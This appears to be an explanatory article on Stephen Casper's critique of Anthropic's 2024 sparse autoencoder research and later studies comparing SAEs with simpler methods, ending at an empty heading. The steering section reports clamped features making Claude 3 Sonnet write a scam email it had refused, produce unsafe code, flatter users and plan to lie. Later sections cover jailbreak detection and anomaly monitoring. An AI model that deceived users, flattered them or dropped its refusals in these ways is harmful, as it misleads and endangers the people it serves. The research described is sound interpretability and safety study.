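# Stephen Casper's May 2024 critique of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder research

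## What did Anthropic report in May 2024?

On 21 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posted *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024* on the forum LessWrong. The post reviews *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which the AI company Anthropic had released the same day. In that paper, Anthropic's team used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract readable concepts from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial language models. Casper admired the experiments but found that the paper did less than he had expected and did not show SAEs to be more useful than simpler methods. He had also begun to worry that "safety washing", meaning work presented as safety research mainly for the credit it brings, might explain Anthropic's recent approach better than practical safety did.

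### From neurons to features

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internals. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Reading these neuron by neuron rarely works, because most neurons don't stand for a single thing such as French or dates. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

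This is called polysemanticity. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give superposition as a hypothesised cause. In superposition, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Near-right angles are enough as long as only a few directions are in use at any moment.

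An SAE is a small separate network meant to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few dictionary items. Each item, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept.

The procedure has two steps. Call the activations for one token $x$. The encoder computes a strength for every feature $i$ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adding a constant, and passing the result through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

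$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that grows with feature strength, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few active features. Each strength is multiplied by $\|d_i\|$, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise the SAE could make the penalty almost zero by using tiny strengths and huge directions. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

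A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features of length 1, "bridge" at (1, 0), "San Francisco" at (0, 1) and "Golden Gate Bridge" at (0.6, 0.8). Let $x$ = (3, 4), $b$ = 0 and $\lambda$ = 0.2. If the encoder weights for the first two features are (1, −1) and (−2, 1), with no constant, their sums are −1 and −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. If the third has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −0.1, its strength is 4.9. The decoder returns (2.94, 3.92), for an error of 0.01 and a total loss of 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.99. Using "bridge" at 3 and "San Francisco" at 4 would rebuild $x$ perfectly, but the loss would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so training favours the single, more specific feature. It also favours a strength of 4.9 over the exact value of 5, which would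 remove the error but raise the loss to 1. Templeton and colleagues list this systematic underestimation, known as shrinkage, among the method's defects.

The SAE learns features without a predefined list of concepts. People, or another language model, name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most strongly.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already applied the method successfully to a small transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer. Their SAE split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Whether the method would work on a model people use was still an open question in 2024, partly because of the engineering and partly because large models might organise their concepts differently.

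Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at the model's middle layer. The team chose the residual stream because it takes less compute to work with than the neuron layers, and the middle layer because they expected abstract concepts to sit about halfway through the model. In early runs, the loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased, and the team used that curve to decide how to divide compute between more features and longer training.

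On average, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs may therefore miss up to 35% of the variance at that layer. Many features were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up about 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves the "34 million" SAE with roughly 12 million working features.

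The dictionaries also lacked features for some concepts that Sonnet knew. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the data. The team estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with on the order of a billion live features.

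### What the features respond to

The best-known feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges and other monuments. To measure how well activations matched a feature's interpretation, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, to score about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high and weak ones lower. The team said it had picked these four features because they had straightforward interpretations. It also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, which is a fairer sample. Opus wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, then tried to predict unseen activations from that explanation. By this test,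 the features were significantly more interpretable on average.

That test measures specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present was harder to measure, and the paper contains only a spot check of this. The team fed in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge feature was the most active one each time. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

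Other features were more abstract. One became active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also became active on division by zero and other faults unrelated to spelling. Anthropic concluded that the feature represents a broad class of errors in code.

Features can also reveal intermediate steps in a computation. Given the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the team switched features off one at a time to see which affected the answer "Sacramento". The five with the largest effect were about Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, roughly the steps a person would reason through. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so it would have been easy to miss in a list ranked by activation. The team called this example somewhat cherry-picked,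 and on some other prompts the same procedure found little beyond features for the input or the output.

### Steering

A feature could track a concept without the model making any use of it. To test for that, the team used steering, which here means fixing ("clamping") one feature at a chosen value while the model runs. They split the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed the feature's strength in the reconstruction, and put the error back untouched. If the chosen value is $c$, the sum works out to

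$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

so steering with an SAE amounts to pushing the activations along one direction, at every token. The paper gives strengths as multiples of the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and most experiments stayed between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum the model broke down and might repeat one token forever.

When Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Sonnet said it was the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…", and Anthropic quoted this in its public announcement. Later that week, Anthropic let the public try the altered model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model advised spending $10 on the bridge toll and, when asked for a love story, told of a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy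 day. *Golden Gate Claude* by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports that when he asked the model to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it.

The code-error feature worked in both directions. At three times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message for a correct program; at minus five times, it gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. The other results took much the same form:

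| Feature | Clamped at | Normal output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5× | Correctly works out that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 2 | Answers 3, and explains that the function adds |
| Unsafe code | 5× | A C program that allocates enough memory and frees it | The same program with a buffer overflow and no freeing of memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Tells a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" that the saying is old | Calls the user "an unmatched genius" |
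| Scam emails | 10× | Refuses to write an email asking someone for money | Writes one, asking for $1,000,000 |
| Dialogue and assistants | −2× | Introduces itself as an AI made by Anthropic | "I am a person who is here to help you" |

These results are striking, and they show that the directions affect what the model writes. They are weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary use. The team found that interesting results usually required setting a feature outside the range it reached on the SAE's training data, perhaps because related features normally rise together and the experimenters were changing only one. The table also consists of single examples. One is less dramatic than it looks because the request behind the scam email, as printed in the paper, never mentions a scam.

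### The "safety-relevant" features

Several of those features belong to a group that the team calls safety-relevant because they plausibly relate to ways an AI system could do harm. The group includes features for backdoors in code, biological weapons, manipulation, seizing power, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The team found most of them by giving the model a few prompts on a theme and checking which features became active. When the team clamped a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum, Sonnet's written-out reasoning included a plan to lie to the user.

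In the paper's one worked case of correcting deception, a prompt asks Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet claims to have done so, though a transformer cannot forget a word on request. The researchers looked at the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it at twice its maximum, Sonnet produced the word and explained that it could not really forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The demonstration is neat, but it covers only one prompt, and the researchers already knew the answer was false. It doesn't show how often the conflict feature would flag a lie nobody had spotted, or how often it would be active when the model was being truthful.

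Templeton and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that a model trained on many stories of betrayal and killer robots will naturally have features for both. They did not think the existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They wanted to know when the features become active, for instance during jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), but left that question for later. They also stated that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They compared the features with other steering methods only in a small, informal trial against directions built from a handful of example texts.

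A deeper problem was that the team had no agreed way to tell whether an SAE had succeeded. Most machine learning has a target to optimise, but an SAE's loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which is only a proxy for interpretability. Nobody knew the right balance between accuracy and sparsity, or how to recognise it. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected that finding them all with current methods would take far more computing power than training Sonnet had.

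### The engineer's standard

Casper judged the paper by standards he had set out the year before. On 9 February 2023, under the username scasper, he began a series of posts with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, in which he called AI safety fundamentally an engineering problem and complained of a wide gap between interpretability research and anything engineers could use. He values an interpretability method for helping someone do a practical task, such as predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs or making a specific change to its behaviour, and he rates a sophisticated method no higher than a simple one that does the task equally well. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he said that the field needs a mix of basic and practical research, but that most interpretability work in AI safety was aimed at basic understanding and that powerful systems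 might arrive soon. He also argued that practical tests give a clearer signal of progress, since it is hard to know how valuable an insight into a network is until somebody tries to use it.

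## What had Casper predicted, and what does his score of −0.74 mean?

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic published its next SAE paper, Casper posted ten predictions about what it would contain, each with a probability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reprinted them in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*. Casper expected some promising proofs of concept but probably no practical use of SAEs that outcompeted existing tools. When the paper came out, he announced, correctly, both that he had gone "10 for 10" and that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

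### The ten predictions

For five of the last seven items, Casper named a baseline, meaning the simpler or standard method that SAEs would have to beat to be worth using.

| | Prediction | Probability | Baseline named | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Eye-test" experiments: people look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether they form a coherent concept | 99% | None | Yes |
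| 2 | Streetlight edits: researchers pick features that already look readable and turn them up or down | 95% | None | Yes |
| 3 | A cherry-picked proof of concept for some useful type of task, such as debugging a model | 80% | None | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning the model through small trained adjustments to SAE features | 20% | LoRA | No |
| 5 | Passive scoping: running the model through its SAE so that it loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | Non-sparse autoencoder, distillation | No |
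| 6 | Finding and manually fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did contain | 25% | Data screening | No |
| 7 | Finding and manually fixing a new bug that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | None | No |
| 8 | Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, by how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations | 15% | Non-sparse autoencoder | No |
| 9 | Latent adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | None | No |
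| 10 | Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by looking at the features first | 5% | Model editing, efficient fine-tuning | No |

Casper calls a test "streetlight" when it uses a case chosen because the method already looked good there. He expected the first three items because earlier interpretability papers had done them all, and he added that none of the three would show that SAEs were competitive with other techniques.

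Item 4 concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation, so engineers often use parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which trains a small correction to the original weights without changing them. Casper's version would train a few multipliers and offsets on the SAE's features. He thought this might be a good practical use of SAEs, but he didn't count it as interpretability because it would work equally well if nobody knew what the features meant.

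Passive scoping (item 5) would use a weakness of SAEs, their imperfect reconstruction, as a safety measure. The model would run on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the true activations $x$, and the error would be discarded. An SAE trained only on ordinary, acceptable uses might poorly reconstruct the activations that the model needs for anything else. A model that gives bomb-making instructions when jailbroken might then lose that ability, even if nobody had looked for it or known it existed. Anthropic's steering experiments did not have this effect because the team added the error back. To be useful, the SAE would have to outperform both an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty and distillation, in which engineers train a second model to imitate the first on chosen data.

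Item 8 uses the same error to detect anomalies. An SAE learns to rebuild the activations it usually sees, so it should rebuild unusual ones less accurately. The toy dictionary from the previous section had features at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and feature strengths can't be negative. It rebuilt (3, 4) with an error of 0.01, but the closest it could come to (−3, 4) is (0, 4), an error of 9. A monitor could flag any token whose error passed some threshold. Casper called this "zero-shot" detection because it needs no examples of the anomalies. The threshold would be harder to set for a real SAE, since Anthropic's SAEs rebuilt even ordinary activations imperfectly.

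Latent adversarial training (item 9) builds on ordinary adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The latent version searches for disturbances to the model's activations instead. With an SAE, the search would run over changes $\delta_i$ to the feature strengths:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\Big(\theta,\; x + \sum_i \delta_i d_i\Big)$$

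Here $L$ measures how badly the model behaves, $\theta$ is its weights and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The inner step finds the worst disturbance, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. Casper suspected that Anthropic was interested in this kind of training but not working on it, and said he might try it himself.

Casper thought items 7 and 10 were the least likely. For item 7, he said he would be really impressed if an SAE that had never seen an example of defection helped somebody fix a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until some trigger appears. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could run this test cleanly, because any large body of human text is full of deception. For item 10, Casper suggested taking a random sample of edits from the paper on MEMIT, a method for changing many of a model's stored facts at once, and trying to make the same edits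 with SAEs. He thought Anthropic wouldn't try this and that it wouldn't work well.

### Working out the score

For each thing Casper had predicted with probability $p$, he gave the paper $1-p$ points if it did that thing and $-p$ points if it did not. The three successes add 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26. The seven misses subtract 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.00, so the total is −0.74.

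There is a shorter route to the same number. If $o_i$ is 1 when item $i$ happened and 0 when it didn't, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (o_i - p_i) = \sum_i o_i - \sum_i p_i = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

The score is the number of things Anthropic did minus the number Casper expected on average. He thought each of the last seven items was unlikely, but their probabilities add up to 1, so he expected about one of them to happen, and none did. This is how he could find the paper disappointing even though all ten of his predictions were on the right side of 50%.

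So the score measures how well the paper met Casper's hopes, and is a poor measure of his skill as a forecaster. Forecasting skill is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. Casper's ten predictions score about 0.02, which is very good, although he said the first three were easy.

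Casper gave no margin of error for the −0.74, but his probabilities are enough to calculate one. Suppose the ten items were independent of one another. The number that happen then has a variance of $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \approx 1.04$ and a standard deviation of about 1.02, which puts the paper roughly 0.7 standard deviations below expectation. The chance that none of the seven unlikely items happens is

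$$0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.33$$

Multiplying by the chance that the first three all happen (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80) gives a probability of about 25% for the exact combination of outcomes he saw, higher than for any other combination. Even if all his probabilities were exactly right, he would score −0.74 or lower about 43% of the time.

The evidence is weaker still because the items probably weren't independent. A team that had set out to beat baselines on one practical task might well have tried several, so successes and failures would each tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where none of the other six could happen unless item 6 did, the chance of seeing none of the seven would be 75%. The paper's total of three did fall short of the predicted 3.74, but a shortfall of this size is weak evidence that Anthropic did worse than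 Casper had reason to expect. His criticism depends much more on which items were missing, since those were the ones that could have shown SAEs to be useful in practice.

### Why item 3 counted and item 6 did not

The score also depends on Casper's judgement that Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features satisfied item 3 but not item 6. If he had counted both items, the score would have been +0.26, and the paper would have exceeded his expectations. If he had counted neither, the score would have been −1.74.

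Casper did not count item 6 as achieved because the paper did not find and remove a harmful behaviour *competitively*. That condition appears only in the explanation under his original prediction, not in its headline. He wrote there that such a fix would be "a win" but that, to be useful, it would have to compete with some way of screening harmful material out of the data. It isn't clear whether his 25% was for the fix alone or for a fix that also beat data screening.

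When a LessWrong commenter asked whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task, Casper replied that they were good experiments and the reason he had given credit for item 3. He did not count them for items 6 or 10 because he thought Anthropic had picked edits that were easy to find with SAEs, whereas he wanted a list of edits fixed in advance and then carried out with SAEs. He also objected that Anthropic had not compared them with a baseline, though researchers can also make specific changes to a model through fine-tuning, other forms of steering, more careful data selection and other methods. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power to train before anyone can make the first edit.

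His verdict on item 6 is justified even without the competitiveness condition. Most of the safety demonstrations made Sonnet behave worse, by writing the scam email or the insecure program. The closest any came to a repair was correcting Sonnet's false claim to have forgotten a word, which was hardly a harmful behaviour that needed fixing. His verdict on item 3 is more generous, because Templeton and colleagues said they had not shown that any feature was useful for safety.

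Mowshowitz accepted much of this but thought the standard was unreasonable for a single paper. He saw Casper as asking whether the technique outcompetes the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether it works and what it can do. He agreed that item 6 came closest to something the paper should have included, "but at some point you need to ship".

### The second set of predictions

Casper tried again on 11 October 2024 with *EIS XIV: Is mechanistic interpretability about to be practically useful?*, which sorts safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers of rigour. In the lowest, "pontification", researchers assert an interpretation without testing it. In the second, basic science, they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and check it. The third tier covers useful types of task done in toy settings or settings chosen because they are easy to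 study. Casper put Golden Gate Claude there. He called it impressive but wished Anthropic had tried to make a model unlearn something instead. The fourth, "useful engineering", requires a tool that does something no other method does, or does it better. The top tier requires a net benefit to safety, meaning that the tool reduces risk more than it helps people build more capable systems.

He thought research had barely reached the fourth tier and had not reached the fifth. His example of fourth-tier work was a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

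The post also made eight new predictions, this time about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Casper now wrote the competitiveness condition into every one, which removed the ambiguity that had surrounded item 6. Seven of the eight have a close counterpart in the May list:

| To do competitively with suitable baselines | May 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | 60% |
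| Find new inputs that make the model fail | Not listed | 20% |
| Detect anomalies | 15% | 20% |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the training data did not contain | 5% | 15% |
| Fine-tune the model through SAE features | 20% | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits | 5% | 15% |
| Latent adversarial attacks or training | 10% | 10% |
| Make the model robust against harmful behaviours that the training data did not contain | 20% | 10% |

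The large change is in the first row. Casper had become more hopeful about SAEs than his May review might suggest. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that includes SAEs, might be on the verge of being useful.

The eight probabilities add up to 165%. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that this was far too high. He expected a sum well under 100%, at least for a Google DeepMind paper. If the company's interpretability team got good results on any one item, it would probably write a paper about that item alone, and it might equally publish negative results or something not on the list. He also thought "the next paper" was a fragile criterion because it depended on what a team considered enough for one paper, and he recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date.

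Casper replied that 165% meant he expected the next paper to do 1.65 things from the list on average, which didn't seem too crazy to him. He granted that Shah had a point, and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well. But under his scoring rule, a paper that did only the 60% item, however convincingly, would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, almost as bad as Anthropic's −0.74 in May.

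Shah's objection is weaker against the May list, since everyone knew a large Anthropic paper was coming. But it still partly applies, because a team that has finished a study of how SAEs scale has little reason to delay publishing it to get seven more results.

Mowshowitz expected most of the missing achievements on the May list to arrive within a year. He had already opened a market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. It would resolve YES if at least eight of the ten had happened publicly, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, by 26 May 2025. At one point before the close, traders put the chance at 16%. Mowshowitz presumed the answer was no, left a few days for anyone to argue otherwise, and resolved the market NO on 2 June 2025.

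Three items were already done, and a YES needed five of the remaining seven, so the result would be NO whether researchers had managed none of them or four.

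## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Casper's main objection in *EIS XIII* was that Anthropic had not shown SAEs to be better than existing tools. The team had looked through the features first, then chosen edits that those features could make, and had tried almost no other method on the same edits. Using a Golden Gate Bridge feature to make a model talk about the bridge shows that the feature works, but not whether an SAE would help with an edit someone else had asked for, or whether a one-line instruction to the model would have had the same effect.

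The commenter who asked Casper whether steering already counted as a practical task reasoned that an SAE finds its features without human labels. Steering with those features might therefore avoid some failures of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Casper still wanted the edits specified in advance and compared with rival methods, though a fair comparison would be hard. Another commenter suggested the easier check of clamping the sycophancy feature to see whether the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark changes.

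### What Anthropic compared

Templeton and colleagues mostly compared features with neurons. They found the features easier to interpret. They also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons from earlier layers, and it mostly had not. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. These results are a good reason to prefer features to neurons, but Casper was asking how SAEs compare with fine-tuning, prompting and other kinds of steering.

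An appendix to the paper comes closer. The team took seven features that had steered Sonnet successfully and built a rival steering direction for each from one or two texts that contained the concept and one or two that did not. The direction was the difference between the average activations on the two sets:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

They then added multiples of $v$ to Sonnet's activations and tuned the strength by hand. The two methods did equally well on gender bias and agreement. Only the features worked for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

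The features' five wins and two draws are weak evidence that they work better, because the team had picked cases where the features were already known to work and the competing method had very little data. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might match or beat features if they had more examples, and expected features to be valuable mainly for uncovering concepts that nobody had thought to specify.

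### Detecting a concept

The usual tool for detecting a known concept is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. It learns a weight for each number in $x$ and computes a score, $w \cdot x + c$. An SAE probe does the same with a small set $S$ of features:

$$\text{score}(x) = c + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x)$$

The SAE computes its features from $x$, so they can't contain information that $x$ lacks, and they may have lost some. An SAE probe can still beat a probe trained directly on $x$ if relying on a few meaningful features stops it from learning accidental patterns in the training examples. This should matter most when examples are scarce, badly labelled or unlike the cases the probe is later used on.

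In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or spotting ungrammatical sentences. They used Google's open model Gemma-2-9B with SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it, and repeated the core experiments on a Llama model. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

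The comparison tests whether SAE probes help an engineer who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was the best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the methods tried slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help on average when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. Validation scores would have been misleading for mislabelled data (up to half the labels flipped) and for test data unlike the training data, so in those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

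In one of those failures, a feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic's bridge feature had passed a similar check in several languages, but it represented a single well-known landmark, and other features evidently do not always behave the same way.

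An earlier Anthropic study had found SAE probes slightly better than baselines on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues traced at least part of the disagreement with their own results to the baseline. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when reading only the last token of each text. That rose to 19.6% when the probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as Anthropic had, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines were also given a good way to combine information from all the tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, accepts that the choice of baseline matters here but warns that it may not explain every conflict between studies, since they also differ in models, data and how they select features.

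In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results from a test closer to a real safety job, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

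Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features, also did worse than one trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent, and that using too few features was not the only problem.

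The team responded by giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It described its own result as disheartening but not enough to justify the change alone. Failures elsewhere and the difficulty of finding convincing successes on tasks that people cared about also influenced the decision. The two detection studies were not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both studies also used much smaller models than Sonnet. Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary might have done better, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference between about 16,000 and a million features.

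### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) came close to the steering test Casper had asked for. They chose sets of 500 concepts before steering anything and tested every method on them in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, which, if anything, favoured the SAEs. The methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

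A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A model that talks about nothing but bridges would therefore do badly if it ignored the question. The averages were as follows:

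| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Anthropic's appendix had also compared SAE features with a "difference between averages", but used only one or two texts on each side instead of 72. With 72, the method beat SAE features at steering, as Templeton and colleagues had said it might with more data. Prompting beat both by a wide margin. The SAEs steered better than linear probes, and a poor label explains much of their weakness in detection. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that counted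 words and used nothing from inside the model.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' results partly reflected poor labels, since automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag each post with its topics. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On Gemma-2-9B, features selected this way scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several of the site's forums, but below prompting.

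This improvement shows that the original benchmark understated what SAE features can do, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs can match LoRA on a task someone else has set. For each forum, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, after discarding rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to steer well, so they were again choosing concepts the SAE handled well. They also used LoRA's score on AxBench's concepts instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen described feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for production.

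### Removing dangerous knowledge

Casper's sixth prediction was about competitively removing a harmful behaviour. The nearest test of it is unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this on two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for the first model.

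They looked for features that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia text, then set those features to a negative value whenever they became active. Setting them to zero had no effect. In one case, a feature for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model remained more than 99% confident in the right answer when the feature was set to zero, but became equally confident in a wrong answer when it was set to around −20.

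The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that trains a model to have distorted activations on dangerous texts and unchanged activations on ordinary ones. SAEs and RMU could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it seemed to do less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would need to change a lot to compete. The SAE method also left the knowledge in the model's weights, so it would offer little protection against someone who had a copy of the model and could switch the intervention off.

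In a control experiment, the researchers used the biology features to decide when to intervene but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. This removed much less knowledge than the original method on one model but worked just as well on the other. The second result suggests that, in that model, the SAE was useful mainly for detecting when to intervene, and almost any large disturbance to the activations would have worked.

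Later researchers improved the intervention. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a modified procedure that kept more of the model's safe knowledge than either RMU or the original SAE method. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also reports success with an intervention that depends on the context, rather than one applied at every token where a chosen feature is active. The early SAE results were therefore poor partly because the method used the features crudely.

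### Concepts known in advance and concepts nobody looked for

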